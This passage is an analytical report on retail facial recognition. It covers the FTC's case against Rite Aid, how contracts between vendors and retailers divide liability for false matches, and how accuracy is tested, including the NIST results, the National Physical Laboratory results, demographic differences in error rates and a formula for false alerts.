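Employees who used the system were supposed to receive one or two hours of training, but in nearly all cases Rite Aid did not check that they had. The training materials explained how to navigate the website and app and how to add people to the watchlist, with at most a passing mention that an alert could be wrong. Nobody taught staff how to compare two faces. Rite Aid also knew from customer complaints and other sources that some employees were using the system without authorisation or training.

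Staff often went further than their instructions. Between December 2019 and July 2020, when alerts told them to "observe or provide customer service", employees more often recorded asking the person to leave than observing them. They were also supposed to call out the listed person's name before ejecting anyone, which might have prevented some mistakes. But by July 2020 most entries had no name, and employees recorded asking people to leave thousands of times after matches to nameless entries.

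Rite Aid could not easily learn from its errors because it did not count them. Its first system could not record how an alert turned out, and the company set up no procedure of its own for doing so. The replacement system let staff mark an alert as a "Bad Match" or record what they had done. Company policy required them to do one or the other for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

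They still recorded thousands of false matches in those months. The true number was probably higher, because they never classified many of the alerts. The FTC did not publish the number of correct alerts, so an error rate can't be calculated from its complaint.

In the same period, the system produced over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Distance alone doesn't prove a mistake, because organised thieves travel. But over 2,000 alerts followed an alert for the same entry in a distant place too quickly for one person to have plausibly caused both. One entry from Los Angeles produced more than 30 alerts in New York City and Philadelphia, each within 24 hours of an alert in California.

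Another entry produced over 900 alerts in five days across more than 130 stores, including hundreds of alerts in New York and hundreds in Los Angeles. In several instances, staff responded by asking people to leave.

Staff at a store in the Bronx, New York, uploaded a picture on 16 May 2020. By July it had generated over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the system's total for that period. Over 99% of these alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles, across the country. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts and marked all of those as bad matches, but Rite Aid left the entry active.

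The percentages imply that the system sent more than 20,000 alerts in roughly two months, or well over one a day for each store if about 200 stores were using it. A busy pharmacy worker might reasonably have seen each bad match as a nuisance and moved on. Only someone looking at the whole network could have seen the pattern, which is why the FTC expected the company to monitor it centrally. A simple precaution, limiting alerts to shops near the one that made the entry, as Facewatch did in 2022, would also have prevented nearly all the alerts from the Bronx picture.

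Most of these figures come from the last eight months of an eight-year programme, apparently because the earlier system did not record outcomes. The worst figures therefore don't cover the product of Rite Aid's first vendor, which may have been no better. Gizmodo Australia, summarising the Reuters investigation, reported that the earlier system had high error rates, and quoted an employee in a Black neighbourhood of Detroit who said it "doesn't pick up Black people well".

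### What the vendors did and knew

The FTC did not name the vendors, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out in *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), but Reuters had already named them. According to Gizmodo Australia's summary, Rite Aid used FaceFirst from 2012 to 2017 and began moving to DeepCam in 2018.

Besides selling the software, these firms "operated and supported the technology on Rite Aid's behalf and at its direction", according to the FTC. Rite Aid chose the threshold in consultation with them. The first vendor correctly warned that picture quality was "extremely important" and that an enrolment without a good photograph was "not useful", but Rite Aid largely ignored the warning.

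The vendors also heard about problems from the employee who complained about the pictures and from a Rite Aid executive, who told one vendor that an image uploaded earlier that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". The entry for that image included an instruction to contact the police. A vendor also helped keep the data showing that Rite Aid's staff were breaking the company's own rules, including those on picture quality.

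The FTC mentioned these facts mainly to show what Rite Aid knew. It blamed Rite Aid for the decisions that led to shoppers being ejected over doubtful matches: whom to enrol, what staff should do about an alert, and how little to train them. It also held the company responsible for testing, because Rite Aid "did not conduct, or require its vendors to conduct" regular tests of whether alerts were accurate. A retailer can evidently delegate testing, but the FTC expected Rite Aid to make sure somebody did it.

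The complaint contains almost nothing about how the vendors responded. They may have fixed the bad entry quickly, urged Rite Aid to raise the threshold and been refused, or done nothing. It is also unclear who decided to leave the scores out of the alerts, or why the later system apparently had no automatic warning for an entry that matched people in New York and California on the same day. Either omission could have been a fault in the product. The evidence against Rite Aid is strong enough without resolving these questions, but it does not clear the vendors.

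### The safeguards in the settlement

Rite Aid agreed that for five years it would not use facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores or online. It also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same. The FTC's complaint did not specifically ask for a fine or compensation, and the terms in the press release include no payment to the shoppers.

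The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 5 March 2024, lasts for 20 years, and most of it concerns what Rite Aid would have to do if it used this kind of technology again. In guidance for businesses, the FTC summarised the central condition as "solid proof" of accuracy before any launch. Rite Aid would also have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that errors were putting customers at risk of substantial harm and it could not promptly remove that risk.

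The tests would have to take place before launch and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions closely resembling those in the stores, and measure whether error rates differed by race, sex, age or disability. The company would have to train staff every year, including on people's tendency to trust machines, and record whether each alert was accurate and what employees did about it.

Rite Aid would also have to review its watchlist at least once a month and remove any picture that had caused two or more errors. Under that rule, the Bronx entry should not have lasted until July. But a monthly review would have come too late for the entry that produced 900 alerts in five days. An automatic check in the software could have flagged that entry within hours, and the vendor would have been the natural firm to build one.

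Some of the terms deal with problems other than false matches. Rite Aid would need a reasonable basis for adding anyone to a watchlist and would generally have to give that person written notice, with the reason and a way to complain. It would have to acknowledge each complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30. Such a notice might have helped Byron Long in Cardiff, because he could have challenged the accusation while the shop still had plenty of time to find the footage. The requirement would be awkward to apply, though, because Rite Aid did not know the names of most of the people on its list and so could not write to them. Staff would have to hand over the notice on the spot or leave the person off the list, unless an exception for safety or the nature of the incident applied.

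The order also affects vendors indirectly. Rite Aid would have to choose suppliers that could meet its requirements, and require them by contract to comply and to provide the information it needed to assess the risks. A national chain has the bargaining power to insist on these terms, but an independent garden centre or charity shop probably doesn't, so requiring such retailers to get test results from their vendors may achieve very little.

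### Rite Aid's denial and its closure

Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition, Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal. The company described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began to investigate.

The date is a fair point in Rite Aid's favour, but the FTC alleged that the company stopped only after it learned that press coverage was imminent. Fortune (2023) also reported that the Reuters investigation had triggered the decision. The word "pilot" is less convincing, because the FTC described a pilot in a small number of stores followed by expansion to more, and eight years in some 200 stores is long for a trial. In the remarks that Alder quoted, Rite Aid did not dispute particular numbers. Under the settlement it neither admitted nor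 denied the allegations, apart from the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction.

Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, partly because of claims over its opioid prescriptions, according to Fortune. It filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025. Bacon (2025), in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*, reported that the last 89 stores had closed by early October. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that its rival CVS was running 63 former Rite Aid stores and had taken over prescription files from 626 of its pharmacies.

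The FTC's most detailed rules for facial recognition in shops therefore apply to a company that no longer has any. The order also covers Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", but a competitor that bought some of its stores and files is not obviously a successor in this sense. The settlement does not bind other retailers, but they can still use the complaint as a guide to what the FTC considered careless in 2023. A court might have disagreed with parts of the complaint.

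### Why the FTC charged only the retailer

There is a principled case for holding only Rite Aid responsible, and not its vendors. The company decided to use the technology, directed the vendors and employed the people who confronted customers. It could have prevented nearly all the harm by telling staff to do nothing until they had confirmed a match. According to a footnote in Mondaq's *FTC to scrutinize commercial use of biometric information moving forward*, the FTC took a similar approach in 2017, when it charged Lenovo over security risks from another company's software on its laptops. In both cases the agency pursued the business that exposed consumers to a third party's product.

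But the FTC believed it could also act against vendors. Its *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information*, published seven months before it sued Rite Aid, covers the marketing of biometric technology as well as its use. Mondaq's *As biometrics technologies evolve consumer risks follow warns FTC* lists the conduct that the agency said it might consider, including a failure to evaluate the practices and capabilities of third parties, which is close to what Rite Aid did wrong. The FTC later brought a case against a vendor, IntelliVision, over claims about its own software.

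Rite Aid was also a convenient target. It had been under an FTC order since 2010 that required it, among other things, to supervise how its suppliers protected personal information. In the second count of its complaint, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had violated that order. Reuters had already exposed the facial recognition programme. Rite Aid was willing to settle, and adding two vendors would have meant more work and possibly a trial.

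The vendors' disclaimers may have protected them as well. The easiest case to bring against a technology company is that it exaggerated what its product could do, and these vendors had promised Rite Aid very little. A charge of deception requires a false or misleading claim, though it would be perverse if a firm could reduce its legal risk by refusing to vouch for its own product. To bring a case against the vendors, the FTC would probably have had to argue that their own conduct was unfair to shoppers.

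The FTC's decision to charge Rite Aid seems principled, while its decision to charge nobody else looks more like a choice about resources and proof. This is partly a guess, because the FTC has not published its reasons. The case did not decide whether vendors owe shoppers anything, because the FTC did not put that question to a judge.

The FTC has since become more cautious about charging companies that supply AI tools. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate fake customer reviews. An official said in the FTC's announcement that condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" was inconsistent with the law. The law firm Parker Poe (2025) explains that the original case relied largely on possible misuse by customers and did not allege that Rytr itself had acted unfairly or deceptively. Dissenting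 commissioners had made a similar objection in the original case, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) describes the Rytr decision as the first result of a White House instruction to review all the FTC's final orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rite Aid order also falls within that instruction, but it should be easier to defend than the Rytr order because the FTC had evidence of harm to actual customers, including the search of an 11-year-old. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of harm before it calls a practice unfair.

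A facial recognition vendor could cite the Rytr decision in its own defence, and the argument would be good if the vendor had only sold software that a shop later misused. Rite Aid's vendors were in a weaker position because they helped run the system, and a customer had told one of them that a single picture had caused dozens of false alerts in a day.

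## What contracts between vendors and retailers settle

Rite Aid agreed in its contract that the vendor of its first facial recognition system would not be responsible for misidentified shoppers. Software firms often sell on such terms. Contract terms determine whether the vendor or the retailer bears the cost of a wrong alert, and sometimes whether either finds out why it happened.

### How contract terms divide the risk

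A vendor that gives an accuracy warranty promises that its product will meet a stated standard. For example, it might promise that the software will mistake one person's face for another's in no more than a certain share of comparisons, provided the pictures are clear enough. If the software does worse, the retailer can claim its losses. Other vendors use a disclaimer to avoid making such a promise, accepting liability for errors, or both.

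A firm can also accept liability up to a cap. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, caps its liability for products still in beta testing at what the customer paid for them in the previous 12 months. A shop that had paid £1,000 could recover no more than that, even if an error cost it £50,000.

In an indemnity, the vendor or the retailer agrees to pay the other's losses from claims by outsiders, such as a lawsuit by a wrongly accused shopper. The indemnity is worth only as much as the firm giving it can afford to pay.

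Other terms matter before anyone makes a claim. An acceptance test lets the retailer reject a system that performs badly in its stores. An audit right lets one firm inspect the other's records or send in an independent expert. A duty to report errors requires a firm to tell the other what it learns about bad matches. Vendors can also limit how customers use a product. Motorola Solutions' *ComparisonManager Addendum*, for an image recognition product, requires customers to vet and regularly train all users and prohibits uses that would lead to discrimination.

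A retailer may need several of these rights to follow official advice. The ICO's checklist for organisations that use facial recognition includes being able to record false positive rates and to amend the system if they are too high. A retailer can count its own false alerts, but if the vendor sets the threshold, the retailer needs the vendor's agreement to change it.

Bargaining power probably decides who gets such rights. Biometric Update's *Facewatch appoints leading privacy barrister as UK retail facial recognition expands* reports that one of Britain's four biggest supermarket chains has tested Facewatch's system, and that some critics still object to the lack of an independent audit. A charity shop that subscribes to the same service is unlikely to get the access that a supermarket can demand.

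### What Rite Aid's vendors refused to promise

In its complaint, the FTC quoted three notices from Rite Aid's two vendors. In the first, which came from the original vendor's contract, the vendor made "no representations or warranties" about the accuracy and reliability of the product's facial recognition and disclaimed "any responsibility or warranty" for false identifications.

Under the first part of the disclaimer, the vendor did not promise that alerts would be right, so Rite Aid could hardly claim a breach of contract merely because many were wrong. The second part would make it hard for Rite Aid to recover its costs if a misidentified customer sued. Buyers often accept disclaimers about side effects or unusual uses of a product, but this vendor disclaimed the accuracy of the function Rite Aid was paying for.

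In another notice, on at least some of its alerts, the same vendor said that it supplied the information "as is", that the recipient bore "the entire risk" as to its quality and performance, and that the recipient would pay to correct any mistake. The wording closely resembles the standard disclaimer in the GNU General Public License, under which programmers let anyone use and change their software, often for free. Such terms are reasonable for a volunteer who gives away a program, but much less so for a paid vendor whose alert identifies a customer as a suspected thief.

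This second notice may have added little legally. It began "you agree", but a shop worker reading an alert on a phone had no obvious authority to agree to anything for Rite Aid, and a vendor can't normally change a contract by announcing new terms afterwards. The notice was worse as practical advice, because it told the employee who would pay for an error without explaining how to avoid one.

The second vendor included a more useful warning in its alerts. It described each result as a "PROBABLE match", explained that the technology could not guarantee "100% matches" and added, "Discretion is advised." An employee who read this could understand that the person in the shop might be someone else. The warning could also help the vendor argue that anyone who treated an alert as proof had ignored its advice.

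But calling a match "probable" is also a claim about accuracy, and it was sometimes wrong, as with the Bronx entry. Without a similarity score, staff could not tell a probable match from a weak one. The same alert also carried Rite Aid's own instruction, usually to approach the person, and an employee who received both messages would probably follow the employer's.

The disclaimers protected the vendors against claims from Rite Aid, but they also gave Rite Aid a written reason to be careful. The FTC used them as evidence against the retailer.

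### Facewatch's agreement with retailers

Facewatch's Information Sharing Agreement, which retailers sign, divides responsibility by activity. According to Facewatch's summary, the retailer is a controller "when inputting and using your data" and Facewatch is a controller for the services in the system. The retailer must also register with the ICO, display Facewatch's signs and make sure staff follow the user terms and training.

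This division fits some of the British cases well. If a B&M employee wrongly reports that a customer stole something, the retailer made the mistake when entering data. If Facewatch's software and analyst both mistake one woman for another, as they did with "Sara" in Manchester, the mistake belongs to Facewatch's service. If a Sainsbury's manager approaches the wrong customer after a correct alert, the mistake is in the retailer's use of the data.

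It fits less well when a false accusation has already passed from one firm to the other. Facewatch promises retailers that once they enter their data, it will "look after it in accordance with all legislation", and it lists accuracy among the legal principles it follows. A false theft allegation is inaccurate data whether the retailer or Facewatch holds it. Each firm could therefore point to the other's duty, roughly as Facewatch did when it told Byron Long that its users must confirm what they submit.

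*Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, Facewatch's notice for the public, raises the same difficulty. Facewatch warns that anyone who uploads improper data "could be subject to fines or censure by the ICO", but it also promises to review every incident. An alert is only a "recommendation" that a face may match, and the subscriber must verify it. The retailer therefore has to take care over what it uploads and check the alerts it receives, even though Facewatch tells customers in its sales pitch that they "don't need to worry" about data protection.

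Facewatch's public summary covers data protection roles but not warranties, liability caps or indemnities. A data controller is responsible for how it handles personal data, but that doesn't oblige it to reimburse a retailer's legal costs. Facewatch may have accepted such an obligation in its commercial contracts, particularly with large chains, but the summary doesn't show that it has.

### Cloud providers leave the decision to the customer

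Facewatch is also a customer of Amazon, whose facial recognition software it uses as a second check. Amazon sells such software as Rekognition, and its terms leave customers with much more responsibility than Facewatch leaves its shops.

AWS's *Rekognition face matching* (2024), a guide to the product's uses and limits, explains that Rekognition produces a similarity score between 0 and 100 and leaves the customer to decide whether two faces match, by choosing a threshold, using human judgment or both. AWS gives 95 as an example of a threshold for checking identity documents and 80 for finding people in photographs and videos. Looking for suspected thieves isn't much like either, because the pictures may be as poor as those in a home video, but a false match can get someone thrown out of a shop.

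Amazon gave firmer advice in 2018, after the American Civil Liberties Union tested Rekognition on the 535 members of Congress and found 28 incorrect matches. Amazon replied that its default threshold of 80% was wrong for public safety and that it recommended 99% where accuracy was important, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Facewatch's similarity rule also uses 99%, but it is unclear whether Facewatch took the number from Amazon's advice or which of its algorithms produces the score.

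Under its contract terms, AWS requires more of police than of retailers that use Rekognition. If police use it in a criminal investigation and might act against someone as a result, a trained person must first examine the evidence independently. Police must also train their staff and publicly disclose the use. For retailers, AWS merely recommends human review in its product guide, "where appropriate", for decisions that affect people's rights or access to essential services.

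Amazon has also suspended police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to search for missing people. Its strictest safeguards therefore apply mostly to customers who can't currently use the product that way, while Amazon's terms place no equivalent duty on a shop that can. The suspension might not stop Facewatch from sending matches to police either, because Facewatch would be using the software.

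Customers also take on most of the legal risk. Under AWS's terms, the output of an AI service counts as the customer's own content, and the customer must make sure that its use is lawful. The customer is the controller of the face templates, and Amazon is its processor. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) also require the customer to indemnify Amazon for its losses, including reasonable legal fees, if a third party brings a claim over the customer's failure to comply with the law. Amazon can ask the customer to prove its compliance.

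Amazon does indemnify customers for some other AI products. It will defend them against claims that text or images from certain generative AI services infringe intellectual property, but this indemnity doesn't cover Rekognition. The difference is sensible, because Amazon controls how it trains its generative models but not whom a retailer puts on a watchlist or where the retailer hangs a camera. Still, the indemnity shows that a large vendor can take on liability for AI output when it wants customers to feel safe buying the product.

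Elivanova (2025), in *Privacy in Responsible AI*, compared three large cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found that all three use what the industry calls a shared responsibility model. The provider secures its computers and networks, while the customer looks after its data and settings and makes sure it uses the service lawfully. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for computer security, but it leaves the provider with little responsibility for a false match.

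Elivanova reports that since 2022, Microsoft has required customers to submit their intended use for approval before it sells them its more advanced face recognition functions, including identification. A vendor that has approved a shop's plan to look for suspected thieves would struggle to claim later that it did not know about the risk.

Smaller suppliers also tend to make the customer responsible. Under the *Terms Of Service* of Facia, a face recognition company, the client is the controller and assumes "all responsibilities and obligations inherent to such a role". In its 2024 terms, Clearview AI, which sells to police rather than shops, calls its search results "indicative" and does not guarantee their accuracy. A city's 2026 purchase papers show that the company's terms can take effect as soon as a customer starts a free trial, before the customer knows how well the product works.

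But an order form can sometimes override a vendor's standard terms, as it does under Clearview AI's terms when the two conflict. A retailer whose vendor has a similar rule could ask for an accuracy promise in the order form without changing the standard terms, though the vendor might refuse.

### Whether vendors could promise more

Vendors have a good argument against guaranteeing results. AWS expects two businesses with identical software to have different error rates if one uses well-lit selfies and the other uses blurrier pictures from a doorway camera, even if both use the product perfectly. Larger watchlists also contain more people who look alike. Rite Aid enrolled bad photographs after its vendor had warned against them. A vendor that guaranteed accuracy in such stores would be insuring them against their own carelessness, and would have to charge careful stores more to cover the cost.

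But a disclaimer lets a company advertise accuracy without taking responsibility for it. Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy but describes an alert as a recommendation for somebody else to verify. AWS publishes an outside laboratory's finding that, at a threshold of 95, Rekognition correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs of different people in every demographic group tested. The laboratory used sharp, well-lit pictures, and AWS advises customers to run their own tests. None of this is dishonest, but a busy retail manager will probably remember only the percentage.

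The vendors' argument is a reason to refuse an unconditional guarantee, but not a conditional one. If a vendor can publish an error rate for pictures of a certain quality, it can usually guarantee that rate for them. The contract could exclude blurred enrolment pictures and cameras that the retailer has moved. A further benefit is that vendors would have to choose their published figures more carefully.

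Facewatch has less reason than Amazon to refuse a warranty against false matches. It vets the equipment, sets the threshold and checks matches, so it controls much of what causes false ones. It could reasonably give the warranty but exclude false accusations by shop staff and confrontations with the wrong customer. A vendor that only licenses an algorithm could promise less, perhaps only that the software will perform as well as it did in tests.

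### Where the law limits disclaimers

British law limits what a business can disclaim, even to another business. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a firm cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, any term that limits its liability for negligence must be reasonable, as must any term in its standard contract that limits its liability for breach. To decide what is reasonable, judges consider the firms' relative bargaining power, whether the buyer had alternatives and, for a cap, whether the seller could have insured against the loss.

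Whether a supplier can rely on a cap on its liability depends on the circumstances. The computer company ICL supplied St Albans council with faulty software, which overstated the local population and led the council to set a tax too low. In 1996 the Court of Appeal agreed that ICL could not rely on its £100,000 cap, which was small compared with both the council's loss and ICL's £50 million of insurance. In 2001, however, the same court upheld a software supplier's cap against Watford Electronics, because the two businesses had similar bargaining power and had negotiated their contract. By that reasoning, an independent garden centre has a better chance than Sainsbury's of defeating a facial recognition vendor's standard disclaimer.

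If a vendor's false statement about accuracy persuades a retailer to buy, a contract term that excludes liability for that statement must also be reasonable. Keeping the sales presentation could help the retailer prove what the vendor claimed.

American law generally gives businesses more freedom. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales of goods, which let a seller exclude implied promises of quality with clear wording such as "as is", although a court can refuse to enforce a term it finds unconscionable. Lawyers often dispute whether these rules cover software that the vendor operates as a service. Both of Rite Aid's vendors operated their systems for the company, so it might have been uncertain whether the rules covered its contracts.

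### People and regulators outside the contract

These limits protect the buyer, not a shopper whom staff eject, who has bought nothing from the vendor. The shopper also hasn't agreed to the vendor's terms, so a disclaimer between the vendor and the retailer can't remove the shopper's rights against either of them. The shopper still needs a valid claim, which may be hard to establish against a company that had no direct contact with them.

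Campaigners have challenged both the vendor and the retailer, regardless of the contract between them. In its complaint about facial recognition in Southern Co-op shops, Big Brother Watch (2022) questioned whether Facewatch and the retailer had a strong enough justification for using the technology. The group's *Facial recognition support* advises shoppers to request their data from both the shop and the vendor. This is sensible because a shopper has no way of knowing which firm made the mistake.

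A contract between a vendor and a retailer does not stop a regulator from making its own assessment. The ICO investigated Facewatch directly and told the company in February 2022 that it had breached several data protection rules. The following year, the ICO decided that no enforcement was necessary. Calling a firm a controller in a contract also does not settle its legal role. In July 2023 somebody asked the ICO whether Facewatch's retailers were joint controllers of its processing. The ICO (2023) replied in August that it held information on the question but would not release it, partly because it included legal advice.

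A regulator can require certain terms in a contract. The FTC's 2010 order required Rite Aid to include data safeguards in its contracts with suppliers, and signing a vendor's standard form would not have released it from that duty.

### One false match under three contracts

Suppose a vendor's software mistakes a shopper for a listed shoplifter, and a guard ejects her without comparing the pictures. She brings a claim against the retailer, which pays her £10,000 and spends £20,000 on lawyers. The retailer pays the vendor £12,000 a year. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the contract terms are enforceable.

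Under the first contract, the vendor disclaims all liability for misidentification. The second contains an indemnity, capped at one year's fees, for claims that result from false matches. Under the third, the firms split such losses equally, report false matches to each other and can audit each other's records.

| Terms | Vendor pays | Retailer pays | Who has a reason to fix the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
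| Disclaimer | £0 | £30,000 | Mainly the retailer, which can retrain its guards but may be unable to change the software or threshold |
| Capped indemnity | £12,000 | £18,000 | Both, although the vendor's financial reason disappears once it reaches the cap |
| Shared liability with audit rights | £15,000 | £15,000 | Both, and each can find out what went wrong at the other firm |

Even with the disclaimer, the vendor has commercial reasons to fix the fault, because it could lose the customer or attract bad publicity. But the retailer might not know the software was to blame. If it concludes that the guard was careless, which is also true, it may retrain the guard and leave the bad entry or low threshold in place.

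The capped indemnity protects the retailer better against a first mistake than a second. If the cap covers all claims in a year, the first claim has already used it up, and the vendor will pay this retailer nothing for another false match that year. The vendor therefore stops paying just when repeated errors suggest that something is wrong with the product. A separate cap for each claim would avoid this, but a vendor would probably charge more for it.

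Without the cap, the vendor would pay the full £30,000, but the retailer would have less reason to make its guards compare the pictures.

Under the third contract, an auditor might find that the stored picture was blurred and had already caused false alerts in other shops. The vendor could then delete it, and the retailer could tell its guards not to rely on similar pictures. But a proper audit might cost a small shop more than its £15,000 share of the claim, and the two firms could spend still more arguing about the result. A single independent audit for all of a vendor's customers would be cheaper for each of them.

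The results change if the shopper sues the vendor instead and wins the same amount. The disclaimer protects the vendor from the retailer's claims, but it does not by itself entitle the vendor to recover what it paid the shopper. The vendor would need an indemnity from the retailer, like the one Amazon takes from its customers. Under the third contract, the firms would still split the loss.

Perhaps the most likely outcome is that the shopper goes home upset and never brings a claim. Neither firm then pays under any of these contracts, and only the third requires them to tell each other about the mistake.

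## Who should test accuracy before a system goes live

Neither the vendor nor the retailer gains from a false match, and the best time to find out how often false matches happen is before guards start acting on alerts. Rite Aid ran its pilot without counting wrong alerts. That was clearly a failure, but it is harder to say who should have counted them, because "testing the system" can mean three different jobs, and no single firm can do all of them well.

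### Laboratory tests, product tests and shop trials

In a laboratory test, researchers run the matching software alone on a fixed collection of pictures. The algorithm developer has to submit the software. The researchers can make millions of comparisons and give every developer's software the same task, so this is the best way to compare algorithms and to see whether one misidentifies some groups of people more often than others. But the researchers learn nothing about a particular shop's cameras, and they may use a threshold that no shop would choose.

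A product test checks the product the vendor sells, at a threshold customers use, on video of people walking past a camera. The vendor can run the test itself or hire an independent laboratory. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is a good example, although British police bodies commissioned it, not a retailer. The laboratory used video from five police deployments in 2022, when 401 actors, extras and police cadets each walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd. It ran Corsight's software on the video with a watchlist of 180,000 pictures. The researchers knew who the 401 people were, so they could count the people the software missed and the people it mistook for somebody else.

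At a threshold that some live deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist. The rate was 84% on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly bigger spread than the laboratory found between demographic groups. That gap arose even though every filming day was bright and sunny, so the rate in a shop doorway on a winter evening could easily differ by more.

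The retailer has to test the system's accuracy in a shop trial because it controls the doorway and the staff, though it will need the vendor's help with the settings. For a few weeks, the system sends its alerts to a reviewer instead of the guards, who work as usual. The reviewer counts the wrong alerts. To count misses, the retailer also enrolls volunteers, with their consent, and has them walk in at different hours.

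Guards should not be involved in testing accuracy before a system goes live. In *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, O'Shea (2024) examined six months of live use in 25 New Zealand supermarkets for a consumer group. The trial produced five cases of mistaken identity, so the company learned from mistakes that harmed its customers.

### How NIST measures a search

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, runs the best-known laboratory tests. Developers anywhere in the world can submit programs for free. NIST runs the programs on pictures the developers cannot see, without examining how the programs work.

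To test one-to-many search, the kind a shop needs, NIST builds a database of faces and searches it with new pictures, some of people in the database and some of people who are not. It sets the match threshold so that only a small, fixed share of the searches for absent people return a match. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's account of its own results, gives that share as 0.3%. NIST then counts how many of the people in the database the software fails to find.

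The best programs miss very few. Software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round. It said it came first in most scenarios, including the largest search of police mugshots, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). In *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk to computer scientists, NIST's Patrick Grother said he had put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people. Recent programs could find it from a picture taken ten years later in full profile.

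These rankings compare misses, which are mainly the retailer's problem. An innocent shopper cares more about false alerts, and NIST deliberately holds their rate at the same level for every program. A shop may therefore learn very little about false alerts from a developer's first-place ranking. At a rate of 0.3%, a shop with 1,500 visitors a day would get four or five false alerts daily, although with a much smaller database than NIST's it could use a stricter threshold.

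A retailer also needs to ask which version NIST tested. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, its 2019 report on searches, describes the software it tested as prototypes from developers' research laboratories, which may not be what a shop buys. Older software can be much less accurate. Grother showed that two programs from 2014 failed to match two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily.

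Lindsey Chiswick, who directs the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition work, considers NIST's tests helpful but limited because they leave out operational conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. The police have had to learn about live accuracy mostly from their own use, and shops have to do the same with less money and fewer specialists.

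### Poor pictures cause false matches too

Blurred pictures cause the software to miss people, which is bad for the shop but harmless to everyone else. Blur can also make the software rate two strangers as similar. Grother showed an example in which a face only 32 pixels by 24 scored highly against a clear picture of a different person. Both misses and false matches become more common as a face turns away from the camera.

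He advises keeping such pictures out of the software. The retailer can help by mounting the camera at a sensible height and refusing to enrol bad stills. The vendor can prevent the problem more reliably by programming the product to reject any face that is too small or turned too far. Rite Aid's staff ignored its written policy on picture quality, but they could not have uploaded poor pictures if the software had rejected them.

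### Race, sex and age

In 2019 NIST reported that false matches were more common for women than for men, for East Asian and African faces than for Eastern European ones, and for the old and the very young. It still finds such differences in most programs it tests, though their size varies widely. NIST usually sorts people by where they were born, which is only a rough guide to race.

The gaps can be large. Grother gives the example of a 2023 program that confused two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. At the same threshold, it confused two Kenyan women aged 20 or under about once in 200, and two Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. A shop would need a far stricter threshold than that for anybody, but a single threshold does not protect these groups equally.

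Searches have the same problem. With another program, about one search in 16 for an East Asian woman who was not in the database returned a different East Asian woman. For Eastern European men, it was about one in 1,300. Some Chinese programs do well on Chinese faces, presumably because their developers used more Chinese faces in training, so developers can probably reduce these gaps.

The National Physical Laboratory's findings on Corsight's software are somewhat more reassuring. At the threshold of 55 that it used for its main results, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups in false alerts and judged the software equitable. But even with 180,000 pictures on the list, only three of the 401 people caused a false alert, too few to compare groups. When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 50, there were enough errors to compare, the differences became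 significant, and it judged the software not equitable. At that threshold, with 18,000 pictures on the list, the worst-affected group had false alerts more than once in 1,000 passes.

Whoever sets the threshold partly decides how fair the system is. Whoever fills the watchlist does too, because people are most often mistaken for others of the same sex and background. Grother illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a watchlist has 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, and 1,000 innocent people from each group pass the camera. If the software confuses members of the smaller group with one another once in 100,000 comparisons, and members of the larger group once in 10 million, it will produce about 208 false alerts, 200 of them for people in the smaller group. A retailer that enrolled twice as many people from that group would roughly double the group's false alerts without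 changing the software.

### The chance that an innocent visitor sets off an alert

Suppose a visitor is not on the watchlist. The software compares the visitor's face with each of the *N* stored pictures, and each comparison has a small probability *f* of producing a wrong match. This probability is the false match rate. The software therefore gets a single comparison right with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent of each other, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance that at least one goes wrong is the remainder:

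1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When *N* × *f* is well below one, this is almost exactly *N* × *f*, so ten times as many pictures produce about ten times as many false alerts.

The formula assumes that *f* is the same for every visitor and every picture, but the results for women and older people contradict this. It also assumes that each visitor is compared with each picture once, although a camera may catch a visitor several times. Finally, it treats errors as independent, but one bad picture can match hundreds of strangers, as the Bronx entry did at Rite Aid. Connected errors cannot push the chance above *N* × *f*, as long as *f* is the true average for that visitor and that list. But a laboratory average may be too low for a neighbourhood shop, because relatives look alike and often shop in the same places. Grother noted that some programs adjust their scores to keep false alerts roughly constant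 as the list grows. For those programs, the formula overstates the effect of a longer list.

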